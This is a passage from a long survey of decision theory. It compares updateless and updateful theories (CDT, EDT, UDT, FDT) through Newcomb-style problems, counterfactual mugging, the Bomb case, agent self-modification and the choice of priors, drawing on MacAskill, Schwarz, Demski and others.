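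This shows that the objection alone does not refute cohesive theory, but it gives no positive reason to accept the theory. Meacham's positive case rests on how well the theory's verdicts fit our intuitions, and he admits that some fit badly. On the evidential version, an agent should leave the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. On both versions, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Meacham therefore allows that some form of standard theory may still be the best overall. He insists only that its failures in cases without binding count against it.

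### Theories that recommend themselves

Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a theory can be applied to the choice between itself and its rivals. Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending*, relative to given probabilities and utilities, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or fail to follow the rule, since anyone might want a different rule for such a future self.

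Even with these exceptions, both standard theories fail. Before seeing the boxes in transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent prefers the strategy of taking one box to its own. Before the first piece of apple, a CDT agent prefers the strategy of taking a hundred pieces to its own.

Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a decision theory can't be correct if it rejects itself, meaning that it classes using itself as impermissible. A correct theory classes exactly the rational options as permissible, so if a self-rejecting theory were correct, using it would be irrational. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gives the right answer. Pettigrew notes that avoiding self-rejection shows much less about a theory, because a theory that permits every option also avoids it.

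This argument would supply the missing premise in the precommitment argument, but predictors make it harder to apply. In Pettigrew's framework, the value of using a theory is the value of the options it picks, and those options are independent of the state of the world. He shows that ordinary expected utility theory then recommends itself, while many of its rivals do not. When there is a predictor, the value of using a theory no longer depends only on the options it picks, because someone can profit from being disposed to pay without ever having to pay, as the winners of the coin toss do. An updateful theorist can then say that her theory gives the right answer about every act, and that the world happens to reward people who would act wrongly. Parfit's story of the robber is meant to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Anyone who uses Pettigrew's argument against EDT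 or CDT would first have to show that Parfit is wrong.

### What CDT would turn itself into

Suppose an agent can rewrite its own way of making decisions. People who study this question call the result its "son", as in "son-of-CDT".

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at noon will want its successor to take one box whenever a predictor examines it after noon, because the rewriting will then cause the predictor to put in the million. It will want its successor to take both boxes if the predictor examined it at 11 a.m., because nothing it does at noon can affect that prediction. This holds even if the predictor waits until evening to fill the boxes, as long as she uses only what she learned in the morning. For the same reason, the successor will cooperate with exact copies made of it after noon, but defect against a twin that already reasoned like the original agent before noon.

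Son-of-CDT therefore differs from both CDT and UDT. Its choice can depend on the date of the examination even when the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same. A causal theorist won't find this strange, because the date determines what the agent could influence. But it is a problem for the argument that a CDT agent should do what it would have committed to, because that argument doesn't specify when the commitment would have been made.

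Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor who reads your DNA. At any moment after your birth, CDT favours committing to take both boxes. But they note that one could in principle consider the choice from before your birth and imagine intervening on your genes. From that standpoint, genes that lead you to take one box cause the predictor to put in the million, so with 99% accuracy they are worth $979,000 more than genes for taking both. The two standpoints give opposite verdicts, and CDT offers no reason to prefer either. Since an agent can never choose its own genes, it is hard to describe the earlier standpoint's verdict as something the agent would have committed to.

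Meacham uses a similar prediction to argue that binding would not fully solve CDT's problem, since even an agent that had always been able to bind itself would get only $1,000.

When an agent can bind itself also matters for EDT, though for a different reason. Meacham considers an agent whose initial probabilities already reflect what is in the boxes. Because this agent was never uncertain about the contents, it would take both boxes even if it followed EDT and could bind itself. Meacham does not think it faces the usual embarrassment of ending up poorer than people it expected to do better, because taking one box never looked profitable by its own probabilities. Still, the case shows that an agent's first chance to bind itself may come too late to produce the updateless verdict.

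### What EDT would turn itself into

An EDT agent that gets an early chance will commit to one-boxing in transparent Newcomb and to refusing the termite predictor. Updateless EDT gives the same verdicts in both cases, but Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that it is different from son-of-EDT.

Alice and Bob each build a successor to play a game for them in which each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can build either a machine that never pays or an updateless EDT agent that uses its builder's prior. The two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. But Alice thinks her choice of what to build is no evidence about what Bob builds or what any successor will do, and she gives Bob a 50% chance of building the updateless agent.

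If Alice builds the updateless agent, it will reason that paying is worth about −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4, because Bob's updateless agent, if there is one, will do the same. Refusing is worth about nothing, so it pays. From Alice's point of view this wastes a dollar, because if Bob has built the updateless agent and it pays, she gets the $10 whichever successor she built. The machine is therefore worth $5 to her and the updateless agent $4, so she builds the machine.

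The updateless agent uses its own correlation with Bob's agent, while Alice cares only about what *her* choice is evidence for. Finnveden concludes that son-of-EDT would try to benefit the agents with whom its parent was correlated when the parent chose it, and would want to learn more about which agents those were.

This can lead it to help people who can do nothing for it directly. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is good evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, but not the reverse. Each choice raises the chance of a matching choice by one half. If Alice sends money to Bob, she gets evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which does not help her. If she sends it to Carol, she gets evidence that Bob sends money to her, which is worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she helps Carol.

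Now suppose that each link is either perfect or absent with equal probability, and that Alice can pay 10 cents to find out whether the link from Carol to her exists. She can adopt the policy of paying Carol only if it does. If Alice's choice determines Bob's, Bob follows the matching policy, finds that the link from Alice to him exists, and pays her. On average, the policy costs her 50 cents, plus 10 cents for the information, and brings in ½ × $3 = $1.50, so it is worth $0.90. A successor to EDT would therefore pay for this information and act on it.

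Finnveden's argument assumes that nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choice. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, building the updateless agent could be much better. Finnveden only suspects that the conclusion extends beyond cases like this one. Still, the example shows that "act as your earlier self would have wanted" and "maximise expected utility by your earlier self's prior" can be different instructions, even for an evidential theorist.

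### When updateless agents keep their own design

If EDT and CDT agents would change themselves, would updateless agents stay as they are? Demski and colleagues study this question under the name *tiling*. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They study tiling because of AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use in an AI system that would choose to remove it.

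Their first result concerns UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to once any self-modification has taken effect. Under this assumption, agents can be penalised for walking east, for example, but not for running on a particular kind of processor. Given policy fairness, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

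In the proof, a robot has a policy of rewiring itself with a soldering iron. It could instead adopt a policy of pretending to solder and then acting exactly as the rewired robot would. Both policies lead to the same outward behaviour, so by fairness they have the same value, and the robot has no reason to prefer the rewiring. Transparent Newcomb is fair in this sense, because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, yet EDT agents still want to change themselves there.

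Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent settles everything in one calculation, so its earlier self never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in advance, so they turn to UDT1, which chooses one output at a time. A UDT1 agent can fail to coordinate with itself, so it may have good reason to become a UDT1.1 agent. To exclude this, they assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. With this assumption and policy fairness, a UDT1 agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. But this conclusion depends mostly on the added assumption, which they call bold and unjustifiable.

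A third result has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- A self-modifying action is worth as much as pretending to modify oneself, given that one's policy already contains the response the modification would have forced.
- The agent knows that its actions come from the UDT1 rule, though it need not know which actions they are.
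- The best response to one observation, taken alone, is also part of the best pair of responses to two.
- The agent expects a choice made by looking for the best option to be at least as good as the best option.

The last assumption is stronger than it sounds. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call all these results mathematical sketches and note that the third relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own probabilities.

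The results support the claim that an updateless agent can approve of its own design in fair problems, and the case is simplest for UDT1.1. But the agent judges its design by the prior it started with, so an updateless agent with a foolish prior would approve of itself too. Its approval is therefore no evidence that the prior is good.

### Carrying excluded branches forward

An agent can also try to stay consistent by changing how it updates. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents who cannot settle on a single probability distribution. They keep a set of distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set.

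Suppose you cannot say how likely hypothesis A is compared with its rival B, so you judge each plan by its worst case. A fair coin will be tossed. On heads, you get $10 if A is true and nothing if B is. On tails, you choose between a sure $5 and a bet that pays $8 if B is true and nothing if A is. Before the toss, planning to bet has an expected value of $5 under A and $4 under B, so its worst case is $4. Planning to take the sure $5 has an expected value of $7.50 under A and $2.50 under B, so its worst case is $2.50. You therefore plan to bet. But if the coin lands tails and you now ignore what you would have received on heads, the worst case of betting is nothing, so you abandon your plan and take the sure $5.

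*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an update rule that prevents this. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds the branch's expected value under each distribution to that distribution's running total, called the *offset*. In the example, the offset is ½ × $10 = $5 under A and nothing under B. The tails branch keeps its weight of one half, so the worst cases are again $4 and $2.50, and you bet as planned.

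The agent therefore learns from the toss while still counting what it stood to gain on heads, which is close to what an updateless agent does. But the inconsistency in this example comes from judging by worst cases, and for an agent with only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary updating. Aryal and colleagues built a learning agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is accurate enough, but that agent knows the whole set-up in advance and has nothing to update on, so its success is not a test of whether the offset helps with predictors.

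### Motives for someone who is not yet updateless

Unlike an agent that started out updateless, an agent that has always updated needs a reason to pay the mugger, and it must be one she can accept now. Different reasons support different kinds of updatelessness.

She might make a general resolution today to act in any later problem the way she would now want to commit herself to act. The resolution doesn't have to mention coins or predictors, so it can cover Nesov's deal even though she hears of it only after the toss. But what it covers depends on the decision theory she holds today and what she already knows. If she is a causal theorist, it won't cover a prediction that someone has already made from her DNA. If she already knows how a coin landed, she has no reason to commit to paying because of what she would have won had it landed the other way.

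An updateful agent could have a reason to pay, even without having resolved to earlier, if she really cares about the cases her evidence has ruled out or suspects that she is the predictor's simulation. She might instead turn against updateful theories after seeing an EDT agent pay the termite predictor or Beauty accept bets that guarantee a loss. That would give her a reason to look for another theory, but it would not tell her which earlier standpoint to adopt.

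The 2026 proposal to treat paying as loyalty to one's past self does not rely on the disputed third step of the precommitment argument, because its only claim is that people should make the general resolution as soon as they can. A critic who thinks paying on tails is irrational can accept that claim, since even CDT and EDT agents would make such a resolution if they expected to keep it.

The proposal then depends on the psychological question of whether people can keep the resolution. Keeping it may mean giving up something they badly want in order to follow a plan that can no longer benefit them, and a good predictor will reward only those who would do so.

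## Whether judging actions and judging policies are separate questions

A critic who thinks it irrational to pay the mugger after tails can still agree that, before the toss, it was good to be someone who would pay. Perhaps, then, the two kinds of theory are compatible. An updateful theory would be about which action is best now, and an updateless theory would be about which policy or character is best to have.

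In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) defends a version of this view using moral philosophy's distinction between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion is like checkmate, which is how you win at chess, and a procedure is like the rules of thumb that help you play better, such as not bringing your queen out early. MacAskill treats EDT and CDT as criteria for acts, whereas the case for FDT is mostly about which procedure leaves people best off over their lives. He proposes applying CDT to anything one might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. Under this *global CDT*, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what you are like. MacAskill adds that this does not make any one thing both rational and irrational,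 because the act and the disposition are different things.

Abram Demski rejects this reconciliation. He says that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann also holds it, and he finds it very similar to Cole Wyeth's division of the subject. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth distinguishes three fields. *Action theory* is about the best action, and *policy theory* is about the best policy when the environment may read your policy directly. *Agent theory* is about the best way to physically build an agent, given limits such as computing power.

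### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main example against FDT is a case where the best policy requires a terrible act. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note telling you her prediction. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

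MacAskill does not specify what the predictor imagined you seeing, and Wei Dai points out in a comment on the critique that this matters. If she forecast what you would do on seeing the left box empty, an updateless agent can plan to take that box when it is empty and the right one when it sees a bomb. The case divides the theories only if she forecast your response to seeing the bomb. The 2026 post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* stipulates that she did so in its version, where the safe box covers your living room in glitter instead of costing $100.

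Let D be the dollar value you place on avoiding this death, and let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴. Everyone takes the left box if it is empty.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take left | no bomb; pay nothing | bomb; lose D | ε × D |
| Take right | bomb; pay $100 | no bomb; pay nothing | (1 − ε) × $100 |

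Taking left is the better policy if D is below about $10²⁶. If you value your life at $1 billion, always taking left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁵, while always taking right costs almost exactly $100. People accept far larger risks of death for much less than $100 when they drive to a shop.

But now you can see the bomb. Taking left costs you D and taking right costs you $100, so EDT and CDT both recommend right. FDT and updateless EDT recommend left. Critics consider taking left plainly irrational, because you know the bomb is there and nothing you do will remove it. You could pay $100 and live happily, and your death would benefit nobody.

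MacAskill turns this reaction into a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which is that when you are certain of the state of the world and of what each action would lead to, you should take the action with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain what is in a box by arguing that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same conclusion.

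The case has the same structure as the version of transparent Newcomb where the predictor forecasts your response to an empty box, but the loss is a life instead of $1,000.

### Replies, and what they cost

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter compares the critics to someone who calls passengers foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. These comparisons support the policy, but the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, and the person facing the bomb has yet to choose. A closer comparison would be a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards it because flying is usually safe. Anyone who defends boarding has to argue that the odds from before the news should still govern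 the choice, which is the point in dispute.

The hitchhiker who pays the driver in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, as several commenters noted. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay therefore can't accept the principle, but a consistent updateful theorist thinks she should keep the money. Taking the bomb is harder to defend than paying the driver, because the hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued thanks to her policy, whereas the person who takes the bomb has received nothing from his.

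A different reply is that you may not be the real chooser. Suppose the predictor works by simulating someone who sees a bomb, and you are disposed to take left. The simulation then sees a bomb every time, while the real chooser sees one only once in a trillion trillion cases. So if you see a bomb, you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking left saves the real chooser $100. As in the mugging, this defence works only if the predictor simulates you, and it also depends on what you already expect to do. If you expect to take right, the real chooser nearly always sees a bomb too, so your credence in being real is about one half. A CDT agent who expects to take right will then do so, because an even chance of burning to death outweighs an even chance of saving someone $100.

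The defence also requires you to care about the real chooser when you are the simulation. Dai describes someone who cares only about *this* person, whoever that is. She reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because she will soon end anyway, and that if she is real, taking left will kill her, so she takes right. UDT can't represent her values, because its utilities attach to whole histories of the world and don't mark any person in them as "me". Dai thinks human values plausibly include this kind of selfishness, though he sees no reason to build it into an AI. A commenter answered that even she would have committed to taking left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could point out that she made no such commitment, and he wasn't sure how to reply to that.

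Part of the horror may come from the stakes rather than the reasoning. One commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. With an error rate of 1%, the policy of taking left costs 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 on average, and the policy of taking right costs 0.99 × $100 = $99. Taking left after seeing the fine no longer seems mad to everyone, but it still costs $900 more than taking right, so the objection remains in a milder form.

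On the reconciling view, both calculations are correct, so left is the best policy and right is the best act. But updateless theorists hold that taking left is the rational thing to *do*, so someone who praises the policy while calling the act irrational has rejected their claim. Global CDT also has trouble showing that left is the best policy. As with the mugging, judging dispositions changes nothing unless you also set aside what you have observed. Once you have seen the bomb, the disposition with the best effects is to take right.

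*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the word "rational" to the updateful side. It proposes calling the updateless project "commitment theory", the study of how we should bind our future selves to be irrational, and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that much of the disagreement is semantic. Dai objected in the comments that this concedes too much too early. He would first want to rule out a more elegant account of rationality, on which one should do what is rational at all times. The post's author answered that rationality might have two facets. But a person in front of the boxes must make a single choice, and the two-facet view does not specify which facet she should follow.

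### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018). His first example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who refuse. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

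His next case is harder to answer by pointing to the benefits of a good disposition. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and you would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not have been born. FDT therefore recommends having one, and you are miserable. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life. Your own disposition did nothing to bring about your birth, so you cannot say that you have benefited from it. An updateless EDT agent could reach the same verdict as FDT if it treated its policy as evidence about its father's policy and counted the worlds where it was never born.

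Schwarz also doubts that FDT is well defined. An FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by the ordinary rules for such suppositions the opaque box would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is logically possible.

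MacAskill raises a related problem about when two things run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the sign means to their users. He also notes that a predictor might base her prediction only on whether you are Scottish or English. She would not be running anything like your algorithm, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes, although the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on her method. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) replies by restricting the problem to cases where you and the predictor depend on the same function, as you and a calculator do when you predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42. It argues that one-boxing then follows. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as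 game theory* (2026) concedes that FDT may be underdefined but argues that better-defined variants can achieve what FDT attempted.

These problems of definition don't affect updateless EDT, because it compares policies by ordinary conditional probabilities. The bomb and blackmailer cases, however, count against both theories.

Schwarz thinks refusing and cooperating seem attractive because they suit agents with different values. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners who stay silent serve one year each, and two who confess serve five each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences counts 2 years for joint silence and 10 for every other outcome, so silence is never worse for her and is better if her twin is silent. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer, and this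 is the right choice under CDT. Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by making a CDT agent care about others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

### The argument from winnings

Defenders of FDT often argue from results, as one-boxers have long done by asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality left her worse off.

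The answer depends on whom you compare. The table shows which group is better off in five problems under three comparisons. It uses the same figures as before, and the first two rows assume a 99% accurate predictor.

| Problem | Among everyone who enters the problem | Among people who have observed the same thing | With everything the act cannot affect held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-boxers, by $979,000 | one-boxers, by $979,000 | two-boxers, by $1,000 |
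| Transparent Newcomb, full box | one-boxers, by about $979,000 | two-boxers, by $1,000 | two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Termite letter | refusers, by $990 | payers, by $999,000 | refusers, by $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | payers, by $4,950 | refusers, by $100 | refusers, by $100 |
| Bomb, in sight | left-takers, by about $100 | right-takers, by a life less $100 | right-takers, by a life less $100 |

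The three comparisons correspond to updateless EDT, EDT and CDT, in that order. Each theory does best by its own measure, so showing which agents do best does not by itself settle which measure to use. The argument is stronger when a theory does worse on two of the comparisons. CDT agents do worse than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem even among people with the same evidence. EDT agents lose money over the termite letter even with the state of their houses held fixed. In the other three problems, only someone who already counts people with different observations will conclude that the updateless agent does better.

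A two-boxer can also reply, as Lewis did, that some problems reward irrational people. If a billionaire pays everyone who believes that the sky is green, the believers will be richer, but their belief will still be unreasonable. MacAskill adds that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on her surroundings. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed some other theory.

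Yudkowsky and Soares set such worlds aside as "unfair", in a sense close to the policy fairness of the tiling results. The people doing the burning respond to the theory itself, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent would do. This distinction answers the example of the burnings, since anyone can invent a world that punishes any given theory. It is a weaker reply to the two-boxer, because, as Schwarz points out, a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair as well. The outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents usually do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, though he grants that he can't prove it is the right test.

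Demski says precisely what it means for updateless agents to win, which is that they get the highest expected utility according to the problem's prior. MacAskill finds this standard unattractive. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you found that you prefer hummus. He argues that choosing by the prior would get you avocado. But the standard applies to policies, and here, as with the urn, the best policy responds to what you learn, so an updateless agent takes the hummus.

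### Judging designs instead of giving advice

Demski has since argued that the reconciling view misdescribes decision problems. He starts from three accounts of what decision theory is for. On the *advice stance*, it studies what to tell someone who faces a choice. On the *design stance*, it studies which decision procedures work well when put into problems. On the *naturalist stance*, it helps us understand the agents we find in the world.

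An adviser needs to know only the person's present beliefs and values and the available actions, which Demski together calls a *decision-point*. Someone who has seen that the clear box is full is certain of its contents, so the best advice at that decision-point is to take both boxes. If decision problems were nothing more than decision-points, updateless theories would be answering a different question.

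On the design stance, a *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* is a function, possibly random, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and its utility. The problem may call the procedure at several decision-points, but it may not inspect the procedure's code. Transparent Newcomb calls the procedure once with a hypothetical full box, to determine whether to fill the real one, and again with the real boxes, which is the only call the adviser sees.

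This definition also shows that some problems could not occur as described. In the smoking lesion, smoking is supposed to be a sign of cancer. But if everyone in the problem follows CDT, they all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking doesn't indicate cancer. CDT agents who know this can't believe that the statistics apply to them. Viewed as a decision-point, the case is consistent, because a person can hold the beliefs it supplies without violating any axiom of probability. Demski thinks there is something wrong with blaming a procedure for its choices after giving it false beliefs. He therefore requires some form of *calibration*, where the beliefs a problem supplies must match what happens when that procedure is in it. He offers two versions of this requirement.

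Each call to the procedure comes with an observation, and observation calibration requires the agent's probabilities to equal the true probabilities given that observation. The observation can be hypothetical. The predictor may ask about a full box even if the real one ends up empty, as long as the agent's beliefs are correct for someone who really sees a full box. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition, but the smoking lesion does not meet it for CDT.

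**Subjective-state calibration** requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions when the problem puts it in that state of belief, including the predictor's hypothetical ones. The plain version of transparent Newcomb fails this requirement for a two-boxer. If the predictor is perfect, the real box is always empty, and a two-boxer is certain that the box is full only in the predictor's imagination. Repairing the problem requires the agent to believe only that the box *appears* full and to allow for the possibility that the predictor is imagining it. An updateful agent then has the information it needs to choose well, as in the arguments about being a simulation.

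Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general, permitting powerful predictors without requiring agents to suspect that they are imaginary. If you accept it and judge procedures by their average performance in a problem, the updateless procedure is best. An agent following it takes one box in transparent Newcomb and pays the mugger. The Bomb case also satisfies observation calibration, since the predictor's rare errors allow a left-taker to see a bomb, and the same standard favours taking left. The drawback, which EDT and CDT avoid, is that someone must supply the agent with a prior.

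Demski's last argument comes from the naturalist stance, on which we recognise an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose. Such a collection does not usually work against itself, but an updateful agent sometimes does. Before the predictor examines it, the agent would pay up to about $100 for a device that forces it to take the left box. Once it sees the bomb, it would pay almost anything to have the device removed. Demski thinks that treating actions and policies as separate subjects ignores what makes these the decisions of one agent, since it would make this no more of a conflict than a disagreement between two people.

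### What an updateful theorist can refuse

An updateful theorist can reject the design stance from the outset. Lewis held that decision theory should also say what is rational for a partly rational agent, including one who doesn't know its own mind, so he would not have required calibrated self-knowledge. Demski replies that a designer does not deliberately build flaws into a design, but this answers Lewis only if the aim is to design agents. Someone who wants advice may ask, as Schwarz does, what to do at a decision point regardless of how she got there.

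She can also accept the design stance for designers but deny that it governs acts. A procedure's average performance includes runs that her observation has ruled out. An engineer has good reason to count those runs, because he doesn't know which will occur. The person looking at the bomb knows which run she is in, and Demski's definition of a decision problem gives her no independent reason to decide as if she didn't.

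A theorist who accepts both the design stance and the need for calibration can still choose the second version, which favours updateful procedures. Demski says he could come to see the two conditions as equally expressive, which would remove his reason for preferring the first. But the second version assumes a disputed view about how to form self-locating beliefs.

The demand that an agent's decisions share a purpose is harder to dismiss, but Demski does not think it forces anyone to be updateless. For someone who cares only about the real world, the mugger's coin toss determines what she values as well as what is true, so she may refuse to pay. Demski suggests a range of positions, from a fully updateful agent, which treats every fact it learns as bearing on what it should care about, to a fully updateless agent, whose values no observation can change because it was never uncertain about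 them.

He describes this picture as unfinished, and the Bomb case shows one gap in it. A person who cares only about what really happens might take the right box because the bomb is real. But before the prediction, the same concern would have led her to pay for the device that forces her to take the left one.

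## Which prior an updateless agent should use

On the design stance, updateless procedures do best on average, but someone has to supply the prior. An updateful agent usually recovers from a poor prior, because evidence gradually outweighs it. An updateless agent also responds to evidence, but it never drops a possibility from its evaluation. If its prior gave substantial probability to a strange world, and its payoff there depends on how it would act in the actual world, the strange world keeps affecting its choices even after evidence has clearly ruled it out.

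### A mistake that evidence cannot correct

Demski gives an example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Your prior allows that you live either on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful theory recommends in both worlds. You turn out to live on Earth, where Nesov's predictor tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for $100.

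Suppose the lizards give $1,000,000 to anyone who would refuse the predictor. On Earth, as before, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. Ann's prior probability for Lizard World is 0.1%, and Ben's is 1%.

- Ann: paying is worth 0.999 × $4,950 = $4,945, and refusing is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000.
- Ben: paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,901, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

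An updateless Ann pays and an updateless Ben refuses, although both are now certain that they live on Earth. No further evidence will make them agree. If they updated, they would both disregard the lizards and refuse.

The lizards, like the rival predictor who rewards refusers, affect Ben's choice only because they care what he does on Earth. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds. Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, a standard broad prior that gives many bizarre worlds non-negligible weight. Even a one-in-a-million prior probability of lizards offering $5 billion would be enough to make an agent refuse.

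Demski also describes a predictor who comes back every week about the same coin toss. By the hundredth week, you have paid $10,000 because you would have received $1,000,000 if the coin had landed heads. Judged by the prior, each week's deal is as good as the first, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

Demski considers a condition called *eventual learning*, under which the agent acts on a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually incorporates any given fact. Such an agent pays the weekly predictor for a while and then stops. An obvious objection is that it would want to change itself beforehand into an agent that never stops paying. Demski replies that a UDT agent with a bad enough prior would probably modify itself too, and that a reason that comes from the prior is not always a good one. He does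 not insist that rationality requires eventual learning.

### Coins made of mathematics

The prior is harder to specify when the "coin" is a mathematical fact. Suppose Nesov's predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is even. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a perfect reasoner would never have been uncertain about the digit. A real agent is uncertain until it does the calculation. To benefit from being updateless, it has to choose its policy as though it didn't know the digit, even though it can compute it.

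An updateless agent can't ignore all of mathematics, because it needs some to understand the deal. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks what the agent should do if the deal depends on whether a large number is prime instead of on a coin flip, and how many rules of thumb about primes it should use. The verdict can change several times as the agent uses more of them. Suppose the number has 100 digits and the predictor, who is never wrong, asks for $100 if it is composite and, if it is prime, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid.

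| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is either prime or composite | 50% | $4,950 | pay |
| About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime | 0.43% | −$56 | refuse |
| It is also odd | 0.87% | −$12 | refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | $32 | pay |
| A full test shows that it is composite | 0% | −$100 | refuse |

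Nothing in UDT tells the agent which row to use.

One of Demski's commenters made the difficulty more precise with an agent that relies on short proofs. The predictor uses longer proofs, long enough to simulate the agent, and finding the coin's value takes a still longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. To do that, it would have to know that the coin's value can't be found easily, and an agent too weak to find the value is also too weak to prove this.

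Demski answered that the agent could guess from experience, or from the assumptions cryptographers make, that the coin is hard to solve. The commenter then suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a program to follow from then on. Demski replied that if the time is too short, the agent chooses using poor beliefs and might pick a terrible program, and if it is too long, the agent solves the coin and loses its reason to pay. He saw no clear line between the two.

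Another commenter proposed using the predictor's ignorance in place of the agent's. Demski objected that the agent might then pay for a prize in a world it never thought likely. The commenter came to agree, and pointed out that a predictor could also search for complicated false statements and offer prizes only if they were true. Whether paying is worthwhile therefore depends on how the predictor picks its statements. If it is as likely to pick a true statement as a false one, a policy of paying can be worthwhile on average, even if the statement it picks this time is obviously absurd.

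### When the agent can work out the forecast

Knowing too much mathematics can also make an agent lose money in the actual world. In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent works out the predictor's forecast, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger theory in which one can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

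In the first version, the agent has the stronger axioms but checks only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches without limit. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

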